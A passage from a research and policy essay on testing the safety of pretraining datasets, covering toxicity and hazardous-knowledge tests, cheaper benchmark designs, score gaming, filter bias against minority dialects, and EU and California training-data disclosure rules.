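of documents, and about 85% of those are harmless. Doubling the harmful text to 0.4% raises the flagged share only to 1.36%, so a large difference between two corpora would look small.

Classifiers sometimes rate harmless text as harmful. When Maini's team tested language models as classifiers, one gave an article about robotic sunglasses a 4 for self-harm and radiation, and another gave kindergarten Christmas worksheets a 3 for "illegal activity". Phrase counts can also include harmless text. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) ran seven filters on samples of Common Crawl and found that "married to" was one of the five most common matches for a list of hateful terms.

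They also found that harm classifiers disagree. The classifier behind Dolma's hate filter flagged 2,649 sentences, and a second popular tool flagged only 35.8% of those. Scan results for two corpora are therefore comparable only if the same classifier produced both. Quality filters can't replace a scan, since one that favors text resembling Wikipedia kept 85% of all sentences and more than 90% of those the harm filters had flagged.

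### Testing every base model

A paired test gives the model an opening and two possible endings, one safe and one unsafe, and compares their probabilities. If x is the opening, u the unsafe ending and s the safe one, the score for a pair is

m = log p(u | x) / |u| − log p(s | x) / |s|

where |u| and |s| are the lengths of the endings in tokens. When m is positive, the model favors the unsafe ending. The suite would report the share of pairs with a positive m and also the average m, which can reveal a shift too small to change which ending is favored. Tice's team used a two-option format for its scenarios about misaligned AI. A version covering insults, crime and other harms is hypothetical.

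In *From Understanding to Generation*, Hangya, Küch and Gold (2025) provide some evidence for using pairs. They converted tests in which a model writes its answer into multiple-choice tests, which cut evaluation time by a factor of 35 on average. On trivia questions, the multiple-choice scores of eight base models during training had an average correlation of 0.87 with their written-answer scores. The correlation was −0.58 when the researchers used only the probability of the right answer, without comparing it with wrong answers. That is a reason to distrust measures that lack such a comparison, such as how well a model predicts posts from 4chan. However, all four skills they tested were capabilities, so the result may not hold for safety.

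The choice of endings could also spoil the test. If every safe ending is a chatbot-style refusal, nearly all base models will favor the unsafe ending, because web pages rarely contain refusals. The test would then mostly measure how much chatbot text is in the corpus. To avoid this, writers would need to match the two endings in length, tone and fluency.

The standard sampled-continuation test for toxicity is *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020). Maini's team extended the idea to other harms by rewording harmful requests from existing test sets as unfinished text, which a base model will naturally continue. A classifier then judges, yes or no, whether each continuation is an instance of the harmful behavior. For a standard suite, everyone would have to use the same prompts, the same version of the classifier and the same temperature, the setting that controls how random the output is. A weak model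 could still get a good score by writing nonsense, so the suite should also report how many continuations are incoherent.

The hazardous-knowledge test could start from WMDP, using the harder versions that O'Brien's team made. Accuracy on this test alone would largely repeat the capability ranking in reverse, so the suite should report it beside accuracy on ordinary biology. If two corpora both produce models that score 45% on ordinary biology, but one scores 40% on the hazardous questions and the other 31%, the second corpus has left out some hazardous material in particular. If a model is at chance on both tests, the suite should report that it is too small to measure, because the low hazardous-knowledge score alone would look like good news.

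### Testing the finalists

Post-training every candidate model takes more work than the other tests, so a team could save it for the last few corpora. The model trained on each of these would get the same light safety tuning and then some harmless fine-tuning on math, because differences between the models can disappear after the safety tuning and return after the math.

Maini's team has published a workable procedure. The team tuned its models on a public collection of ordinary conversations and two public safety datasets, fine-tuned them on grade-school math, and then sent them requests from four existing sets of harmful prompts. It also gave them 300 requests that sound harmful but aren't, and had a judge sort the replies into helpful answers, unhelpful answers, partial refusals and full refusals.

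A team that plans to use a different tuning recipe should repeat the test with that recipe. A team that eliminates corpora because their base models are toxic when choosing finalists might discard the ones that produce the least toxic assistants, as Li's 4chan experiments suggest. It would be safer to pick finalists mainly by capability and use this test to choose between corpora with similar capability scores.

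### Shortening the tests

Researchers can shorten capability benchmarks drastically. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, a method called tinyBenchmarks cut MMLU from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%. tinyBenchmarks relies on item response theory, a technique from exam design that uses earlier test-takers' answers to estimate how difficult each question is and how well it separates strong candidates from weak ones.

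Flash-HELM, from Perlitz and colleagues, tests models in stages. A new model first gets 20 examples per scenario, then 50, 200, 1,000 and finally all of them. After each stage, the software estimates the model's rank and how far off that estimate could be. Testing stops if the model clearly belongs near the bottom, where a rough rank is good enough. Only contenders for first place get the full benchmark. On seven models that the researchers hadn't used to design the method, it gave nearly the same ranks as the full benchmark with up to 200 times less computation.

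Perlitz's team advises cutting examples and keeping all the tests, because rankings changed much more when they varied the choice of tests. It also recommends covering as many different prompts as possible for a given budget. A team that can afford 10,000 toxicity continuations could take one from each of 10,000 prompts or 25 from each of 400. Suppose that continuations of the same prompt resemble each other, with an invented correlation of 0.2 in whether they are toxic. The 400-prompt version is then only as precise as

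10,000 / (1 + 24 × 0.2) ≈ 1,700

independent continuations.

Nobody seems to have tested whether 100-fold savings would carry over to rare harmful outputs, and there are good reasons to doubt it. Flash-HELM's savings are for ranking models on a broad benchmark, where most models differ clearly. By the formula used earlier to compare two toxicity rates, detecting a halving takes about 80 prompts per model if the rate starts at 40%, 4,700 if it starts at 1%, and 47,000 if it starts at 0.1%. With only 100 prompts, a model that produces harmful text 1% of the time has a 37% chance of producing none.

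Selecting questions by how earlier models answered them could also remove prompts that would reveal safety problems caused by a new corpus. If every earlier model handled a prompt safely, the prompt does not help distinguish those models, so a selection method would tend to drop it. Hangya and colleagues likewise warn that shortened benchmarks can miss key examples and understate a model's limitations.

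*Submodular Benchmark Selection* (Smola, 2026) explains why shortened test suites work so well for capability. Across 5,452 models, two factors account for 90% of the variation in scores on MMLU's 57 subjects, so a few subjects are enough to predict the rest. A benchmark that correlates with no others can't be predicted from them, and safety tests often correlate poorly even with one another.

Prompts that often elicit harmful responses would save more. Before safety tuning, models trained on Maini's ordinary and redesigned corpora had attack success rates of 44.1% and 28.8%, a difference that about 150 prompts per model would be enough to detect. A suite could run a few hundred such prompts on every model and keep the large sets of ordinary prompts for finalists.

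### Sharing results and reusing released models

Teams also waste money by repeating each other's evaluations. Every Eval Ever, a project of the EvalEval Coalition, offers a common file format and a public database for results. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* says each record covers who ran the test and how, which model they tested, which settings they used, and how to interpret the score. Contributors can attach the model's individual outputs, and software converts results from three widely used evaluation packages into the common format. The database has about 230,000 results, which would cost up to $370,000 to reproduce.

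Attached outputs would be especially useful for safety, because other researchers could rescore them with a better judge. But the format lets contributors leave fields blank, and they often do. Developers disclosed settings such as temperature less than 25% of the time. A toxicity rate without its temperature and judge version is hard to compare with other results, so a safety suite would have to require those fields. Contributors might also need to withhold some outputs, such as a working answer to a dangerous request.

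A team could try out the whole base-model part of the suite without pretraining anything, by using the models from FineWeb's ablations and DataDecide. DataDecide includes models trained on a mixture of web text and on versions of it that keep only the top 20% or 10% of documents as ranked by a quality classifier. Toxicity tests on those models would check Longpre's finding that quality filters make base models more toxic, this time with three seeds per corpus. Tests across DataDecide's 14 model sizes would show whether results from small models predict which corpus makes a larger model more toxic.

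There doesn't seem to be a published safety study of either collection. In DataDecide, only the billion-parameter models have three complete training runs. At smaller sizes, the second and third runs stop a quarter of the way through, which makes seed variance harder to measure.

### Gaming a ranked safety score

The main objection to a standard suite is that teams would learn to beat the tests without making their models safer. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people treat it as a target.

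A team could filter its corpus with the same classifier that later judges the model, which would lower measured toxicity more than real toxicity. It could also add text that resembles the safe endings in the paired test. DCLM's ban on training on test questions might not catch paraphrases. Some scoring rules can be manipulated without changing the data. HELM ranked models by how often they beat the others, and Perlitz's team points out that a developer could push a model to the top by entering many slightly worse near-copies of it.

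An independent group could make the suite harder to game by keeping some prompts secret and using a second judge that entrants can't download. It should also score each corpus against fixed reference points. Capability benchmarks can be gamed too, and the usual response has been to check for cheating rather than stop testing. The consequences are worse for safety, because a gamed score gives false reassurance and because one of the easiest ways to lower a toxicity rate is to delete anything that looks offensive, which harms particular groups of people.

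### What toxicity filters delete

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) studied the pages removed by C4's list of bad words, which was originally compiled to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggestions. The list removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% in White-aligned English. In a sample of 100,000 removed documents, only 31% were largely sexual, and others dealt with medicine, law or politics. The team also read a small sample of removed pages that mentioned the word "gay" and judged 36% inoffensive or non-sexual.

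The dialect labels came from a model trained on tweets, so the exact percentages for web pages are uncertain. Still, a gap between 42% and 6% is hard to attribute to labelling errors alone. Dodge and colleagues recommend against filtering web text with word lists.

Stranisci and Hardmeier found smaller gaps for classifiers. Dolma's classifier removed 0.9% of mentions of Western women and 0.3% of mentions of Western men, while Perspective API removed 0.13% and 0.11%. Pornography probably explains some of the difference, since "pornographic actor" was the most frequently removed occupation among Western women. Removing pornographic pages may be reasonable, even though it leaves women with a smaller share of the corpus.

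In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) applied several detoxification methods to GPT-2 and measured its perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. One method multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. The researchers attribute the gap to the labelled data these methods use. Annotators unfamiliar with African American English often mistake it for abuse, and many toxic comments target minorities, so classifiers learn to associate the dialect and the identity words with toxicity.

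All the methods tested act after pretraining, so the results are only indirect evidence about filters. But one method fine-tunes the model on comments labelled nontoxic, which is similar to filtering, and filters often rely on the same kind of labels.

A suite that measured only toxicity would reward this damage. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) offers a way to detect it. The paper separates topic coverage (how well a model handles text about a group) from dialect coverage (how well it handles text by members of the group), and names an existing dataset for testing each. The suite could report perplexity on harmless text of both kinds, which requires neither sampling nor a judge. A team that lowered toxicity by deleting such text would probably see higher perplexity on it.

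### A combined score, a threshold or a separate column

Contest organisers would have to decide how safety results affect the ranking. The invented corpora below show how much this can matter.

| Corpus | CORE | Toxic continuations |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.46 | 9.0% |
| Y | 0.44 | 5.2% |
| Z | 0.43 | 4.8% |

A combined score could be CORE − w × t, where t is the toxic rate as a fraction and w is the weight on toxicity. X wins if w is below about 0.53, Y wins if w is between 0.53 and 2.5, and Z wins above that. A combined score also rewards every reduction in toxicity, however small, which encourages the over-filtering just described. Perlitz's team advises against combining scores that measure different things because this makes a ranking less reliable.

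A threshold gives no reward for improving beyond it. If the organisers exclude every corpus with a toxic rate above 5%, Z wins because it is the only one left. But with 1,000 prompts, each rate has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, so Y might have passed and Z failed in another run. A better rule would exclude a corpus only if its model is more toxic than one trained on a reference corpus by more than the margin of error. Nanochat's leaderboard already uses a broadly similar threshold for CORE. The rule makes most sense for outcomes that later training can't easily fix, such as hazardous knowledge.

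The simplest option is to report the safety score in a separate column beside the capability score, with its margin of error. Nobody has to agree on weights, and there is less pressure to game the test because no prize depends on it. The column also gives readers information that the capability score can't. When Li and colleagues added 4chan posts to their corpus, MMLU accuracy rose only from 31.2% with no posts to 32.8% when they made up a fifth of the text. In Maini's experiments, four corpora averaged between 42.7% and 43.5% on nine capability benchmarks, but attack success after the math fine-tuning was roughly twice as high for the worst corpus as for the best.

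For now, a separate column is the best choice for most of these tests, because nobody knows how well safety results from small models predict the safety of larger ones. Organisers could turn a test's column into a threshold once studies on released models have shown that the test is reliable. Until then, teams could leave the column blank, even if the tests were cheap to run.

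## Proposals for mandatory safety reporting with datasets

Contest organisers, conferences, hosting platforms, funders and governments all have some power to require teams to report safety results if they won't do so by choice. Most of them already have rules or templates for describing training data, but these mainly cover where the data came from and what it contains.

| Who sets the rule | What it covers | Who has to comply | Safety results from a trained model |
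|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM's organisers | Overlap between the corpus and the test questions | Contest entrants | Only the few among the 53 standard tasks |
| NeurIPS | A machine-readable description of the dataset | Authors of papers in its datasets track | None |
| Hugging Face | A page describing the dataset, with a section on risks | Nobody, since uploaders can leave it blank | None |
| European Union | A public summary of training content | Providers of general-purpose AI models | None |
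| California | Twelve facts about the training datasets | Developers of generative AI for public use | None |

### Contests, conferences, platforms and funders

DCLM's disclosure rule could be adapted for safety reporting. *DataComp-LM* explains that the organisers ask every entrant for a decontamination report, which shows how far the corpus overlaps with the test questions, and that they planned to check the highest-scoring entries themselves. This keeps the work manageable because the organisers audit only the results that many people will rely on. For safety, each entrant could run a few cheap tests on its base model, and the organisers could repeat them on the top ten. If those models had 1.4 billion parameters, even the full set of tests priced earlier would cost only $400 to $650 in computing.

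Decontamination reports are an imperfect precedent because they protect the capability score. A CORE score means little if the corpus contains the test questions, so honest entrants want their rivals to file a report too. Reporting a toxicity rate doesn't make anyone's CORE score more believable, so entrants would have less reason to welcome the extra work. The organisers could still require it without their agreement, because teams have to follow the rules to get a place on the leaderboard.

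Conferences can also require authors to report information about their datasets. In 2025 NeurIPS began requiring papers in its datasets track to come with metadata in Croissant, a machine-readable format that records a dataset's name, licence, files and fields. An extension to Croissant has fields for known biases and for personal or sensitive information. Authors fill these in with descriptions of the data, not with results from models trained on it. The conference could add a field for a toxicity rate fairly easily. Software could then check that authors had entered a number, but reviewers would struggle to tell whether it was right. The rule also wouldn't apply to a company that announces its corpus in a blog post without submitting a paper.

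Hugging Face could reach those companies, because many of them use it to distribute their data. Its template for dataset cards, the pages people see before downloading a dataset, has a section on bias, risks and limitations. Hugging Face could refuse to host large pretraining corpora that lack a safety table, or label them as untested. It also makes its own corpora, including FineWeb, so it would be setting rules for its rivals, and it would look better if it tested FineWeb first.

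Funders are the only group discussed here that could also pay for the safety testing they require. A grant for a new corpus could cover the four weeks of engineering time that testing might take, which would remove most of the cost to the team. This would help only with corpora that depend on grants, which FineWeb does not.

### The EU's summary of training content

Under the EU's AI Act, anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market must publish a summary of the content used to train it. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form. The duty applies to free and open-source models as well, although the Act has an exception for them in some of its other documentation rules. The summary has to cover every stage of training, from pretraining to fine-tuning. For a language model, the main contents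 are as follows:

- **Size.** The provider ticks one of three boxes: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. Dolma's three trillion tokens fall in the same box as a corpus a thousand times smaller.
- **Public datasets.** The provider names and links every dataset that makes up more than 3% of the public text it used, and describes the rest in general terms. If it used only part of a dataset, it explains its general approach to choosing that part.
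- **Scraped websites.** The provider names its crawlers, describes how they behave, and lists the top 10% of internet domains by amount of text. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.
- **Other sources.** The provider states whether it trained on licensed data, its users' data or text from other AI models.
- **Processing.** The provider describes how it respected copyright holders' opt-outs and what it did to remove illegal content.

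The item on illegal content is the one most related to safety. It covers measures such as keyword lists and classifiers, and the Commission gives child sexual abuse material and terrorist content as examples of what they target. It doesn't cover most insults and stereotypes, or virology papers, because these are legal. The form also excludes "data selection practices" such as those meant to make a model more capable. A developer that picked its corpus by comparing CORE scores therefore doesn't have to mention that here, and it doesn't have to disclose the exact mix of sources anywhere on the form.

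The form has no field for the result of a test on any model. The AI Act does require developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, those that pose what it calls systemic risks, to take additional steps to assess and mitigate risks. Such an assessment might show that a finished model can provide too much information about pathogens, but the developer wouldn't learn from it whether a different corpus would have avoided the problem.

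A group that publishes a corpus but no model does not have to file the form, because the duty falls on model providers. The form could still help readers compare corpora indirectly. A provider that trained largely on FineWeb has to name and link to it, so if FineWeb came with a safety table, anyone reading the summary could follow the link to find the table.

The duty began on 2 August 2025, and providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The EU's AI Office was due to start enforcing it on 2 August 2026. The office can demand corrections and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

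### California's AB 2013

California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. The law, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), applies to any person, company or public agency that builds or substantially modifies a generative AI system for public use. These developers must post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets on their websites. The duty covers systems released since the start of 2022, including free ones. Its three exemptions cover systems used only for security and integrity, systems used only to operate aircraft, and defence systems available only to a federal body. Small developers and models that anyone can download are not exempt.

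The summary has to cover twelve topics, including who owns the datasets, how much data they contain, when the developer collected and first used them, whether they include copyrighted or personal material, and whether the developer generated synthetic data. Safety could come up under the ninth topic, whether the developer cleaned or processed the data and for what purpose. Dolma's makers could satisfy this requirement by writing that they removed hateful sentences so that models would produce less toxic text, without having to report whether the models did.

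The law sets no penalty of its own. According to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026), the state would probably enforce it through its general law against unfair competition.

The courts may block California's training data law. xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, sued over it at the end of December 2025. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes xAI's complaint that the law is a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". xAI also argues that the law is too vague and violates the First Amendment by forcing the company to speak. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. *When Courts Become the Regulator*, a commentary by the law firm Jones Walker, stresses that he ruled only that xAI hadn't shown it was likely to win, not that the law is constitutional.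 An appeals court heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November. Developers have to comply in the meantime.

The outcome matters for any future law on safety results, because much of the dispute is over which kinds of facts a state can make companies publish. US courts are fairly tolerant of rules that require businesses to disclose factual, uncontroversial information about their products, if the burden is reasonable. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), which supports California, compares the summary to an ingredient label. The Knight Institute, which works on free speech, also supports the state. It argues on its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) page that laws that help accurate product information circulate deserve a relaxed standard of review.

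In 2024 the same appeals court ruled for the social media company X against another California law, which made platforms report how they define and handle hate speech. The court thought those reports would probably reveal a company's views on controversial subjects, and so were not ordinary product information. A law that made a developer declare whether its corpus is "toxic" could have the same problem. The law would be easier to defend if it required only the percentage of continuations from a named set of prompts that a named classifier flagged, such as 4%. A company might still object that the choice of classifier builds in a contested view, and a judge might take that seriously because researchers disagree so much about safety tests.

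### How well documentation rules work

Early compliance with the EU rule was poor. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched exhaustively for published summaries and had found five by 12 January 2026, more than five months after the duty began. None came from a major provider, although many major providers had released updated models. The AI Office couldn't yet fine anyone, so this is evidence of how companies respond to a rule with no penalty. Many more may have published summaries since August.

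The same study shows how hard it is to judge a written description. The Commission didn't explain how to tell whether a summary is good enough, so Blankvoort and colleagues built a 242-item checklist. Some items measure transparency, such as whether the information is clear and complete, and others measure usefulness, such as whether people can find and understand it. A table of safety results would need a much shorter checklist covering the model, the test, the judge, the settings, and the number of prompts and seeds.

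Disclosures under California's rule have not been very informative. According to Popular AI, OpenAI's summary groups the data for all its systems into broad sources such as public material, partnerships, users and synthetic data, and lists the start of data collection as around 2018. This may be all that a "high-level summary" requires, but it isn't enough to compare two corpora.

Voluntary documentation has had mixed success. Model cards, which describe a trained model, are now fairly standard among developers of well-known models, but Blankvoort and colleagues cite an analysis of Hugging Face that found cards for only 44.2% of models. Many of the models without cards are probably experiments. Reuel and colleagues write that other kinds of documentation, including datasheets, have not been widely adopted, and suggest that developers may be afraid to reveal unlawful uses of data.

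Outsiders can also grade developers publicly, in the hope that embarrassment will lead them to improve. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on 100 indicators, from how they built a model to how people use it. Reuel's team notes that the index has found uneven reporting and covers safety testing only broadly, for example by checking whether a developer reports an evaluation of unintentional harm. A developer could pass that check without comparing any corpora.

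*COMPL-AI Framework* (Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues, 2024) provides a stronger reason to require disclosure. The researchers turned the AI Act's broad requirements into measurable ones and tested 12 well-known language models against them. Almost all did poorly on diversity, non-discrimination and fairness, and the smaller ones generally scored badly on robustness and safety. The researchers think a likely reason is that developers concentrate too much on capability. The framework also defines tests for toxicity and bias in the training data, but the researchers couldn't run those on models whose developers kept the data secret.

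Outsiders can test an open corpus like FineWeb themselves, so a rule requiring safety results would be useful mainly for getting somebody to do the work before other teams adopt the data. For closed corpora, such a rule may be the only way outsiders learn anything about safety.

### Objections to a mandate

A group with a few thousand dollars can't spare an engineer for four weeks, which is a good argument against requiring each team to design its own tests. If 50 teams each spent $16,000 on engineering and $500 on computing, the total would be $825,000. The total would fall to about $41,000, plus the time needed to install the software, if one organisation built the tests for $16,000 and the teams only ran them. A mandate should therefore wait until a shared suite exists. The rule could also require less of small teams, as the EU does with its shorter list of domains, or apply only to corpora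 above a certain size.

A mandate could also produce unreliable safety tables. A team could run the easiest test on its weakest model and report a low toxicity rate because the model's output is mostly incoherent. Fixed tests and published continuations would prevent some of this, as would checking the top entries, as DCLM does. Numbers are still easier to check than a written commitment to responsible data practices.

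**The effect on open releases** worries me less as a matter of principle than as a matter of who ends up covered.

If a rule applied only to published datasets, a company could avoid reporting by keeping its corpus secret, and some teams might stop publishing their data. The EU and California avoid this by placing the duty on whoever releases the model, whether or not the data is public. But a team that releases its ablation models, as Magnusson's did, might then take on duties it could have avoided by keeping the models private, and outsiders need those models for cheap safety tests.

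Legal risk could matter more to a small team than the cost of testing. If publishing a bad result added a 1% chance of a $1 million legal bill (both numbers are invented), the expected cost would be $10,000, twenty times the $500 for computing. Copyright holders already sue over training data, and one stated aim of the EU summary is to help them enforce their rights. A lawsuit over a corpus's toxicity rate is much more speculative, but that may not reassure a university's lawyers, and the easiest advice for them to give is not to publish.

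**Pointing people to dangerous text.** A report that scored every document for hazardous biology would let someone sort the corpus and read the worst pages first. Even a list of the domains with the most such material would help someone who wanted to cause harm. A safety table can omit both and give one percentage for the whole corpus and one accuracy score for the model, while a trusted group holds the details. The table would still reveal which open corpus produces the model with the most hazardous knowledge. This seems a modest risk, because anyone able to train a model on that corpus could probably also run the test.

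### Report or explain

Under a "report or explain" rule, a team either publishes its safety results or states why it has none. The EU form already applies a version of this rule to older models. A provider that can't recover some required information despite its best efforts, or could do so only at disproportionate cost, must state what is missing and justify the gap.

This would partly fix the problem with silence described earlier. If teams have to say whether they ran a test, and answer truthfully, most of those with a result will publish it. But a team can still choose not to test. Suppose readers assume that an untested corpus has the average toxic rate of 4%. A team that doesn't know its own rate has no particular reason to expect better than 4%, so on average testing wouldn't improve its reputation, and skipping the test saves $16,500.

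Reporting that a dataset was not tested for safety therefore needs to carry a consequence. DCLM could mark untested entries on its leaderboard, as it already does with entries whose makers release neither the dataset nor the code. A team with a good reason for not testing, such as a model too small for the hazardous-knowledge test, could state it beside the mark.

### Mandatory results

A rule could instead make every team publish results from specified tests. This leaves less room for excuses, but somebody has to choose the tests, and legal language is poorly suited to specifying them. Guldimann and colleagues cite the AI Act's principle that AI systems should allow "appropriate traceability and explainability", which doesn't specify a measure or a passing level. For explainability, there may be no suitable technical tool. A law that required "appropriate safety testing of training data"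 would have the same weakness.

A law that named a particular test might be worse. If legislators had picked base-model toxicity, the obvious choice a few years ago, they would have pushed teams to filter out toxic text. Li's experiments with 4chan posts suggest that this can make the finished assistant harder to detoxify. Changing the rule would also have taken a long time, whereas a contest organiser can replace a bad test before the next round of entries. The Commission opened its consultation on the training-data form in July 2024, received more than 430 responses, and published the form a year later.

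For now, it makes more sense for contests to require safety results than for laws to do so. Hazardous knowledge is the best candidate for a required test, since later training can't easily remove it. A legislature could sensibly require less, such as having developers state which safety tests they ran when choosing their data, along with any results. This would add one field to existing forms in the EU and California. Many developers would have to report that they ran no such tests, which readers currently have to infer.

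### Safe harbours

A safe harbour protects people from a legal penalty if they meet certain conditions. A safe harbour for dataset safety reporting could prevent a claimant from using an honestly reported result, on its own, as proof that the dataset team was careless. Teams would then have less reason to avoid looking for problems.

Neither existing law offers this. The European Commission states that providers remain responsible under other laws for collecting and processing their data lawfully, so filing a summary doesn't protect them from a copyright claim. Pillsbury's *California Legislature Passes Generative AI Training Data Transparency Bill*, another law firm's note, points out that California's AB 2013 doesn't expressly let developers leave out trade secrets, though it doesn't override other state laws that protect those secrets.

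The protection would have to cover only the report, not the harm. Otherwise, a company could publish an alarming result, release the model anyway and claim immunity. The protection should also lapse if the team misreported its results or left out tests that went badly. Only a legislature can grant it, which makes it slow to obtain, and it seems worth pursuing mainly if teams do withhold results for legal reasons. There is little evidence that they do. Reuel's team suggests fear of legal risk as a likely reason for the low uptake of datasheets, but that fear concerns unlawful use of data, not toxicity.

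### Requiring the models instead of the results

Organisers could avoid many of these difficulties by requiring teams to release their ablation models and leaving the safety tests to others. Reuel's team found that only developers can report authoritatively on matters such as where their data came from, while outsiders already cover bias and harmful content more thoroughly than developers do. The released models would also need little storage. A model with 1.4 billion parameters takes up about 2.8 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so 416 of them would need about 1.2 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

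If the models were available, researchers could choose better tests later, use a judge that the team didn't pick, and test every version of the corpus instead of only the winner. But they might not do so, as seems to have happened with the models that Magnusson's and Penedo's teams released. A funder could prevent this by paying someone to run the tests.
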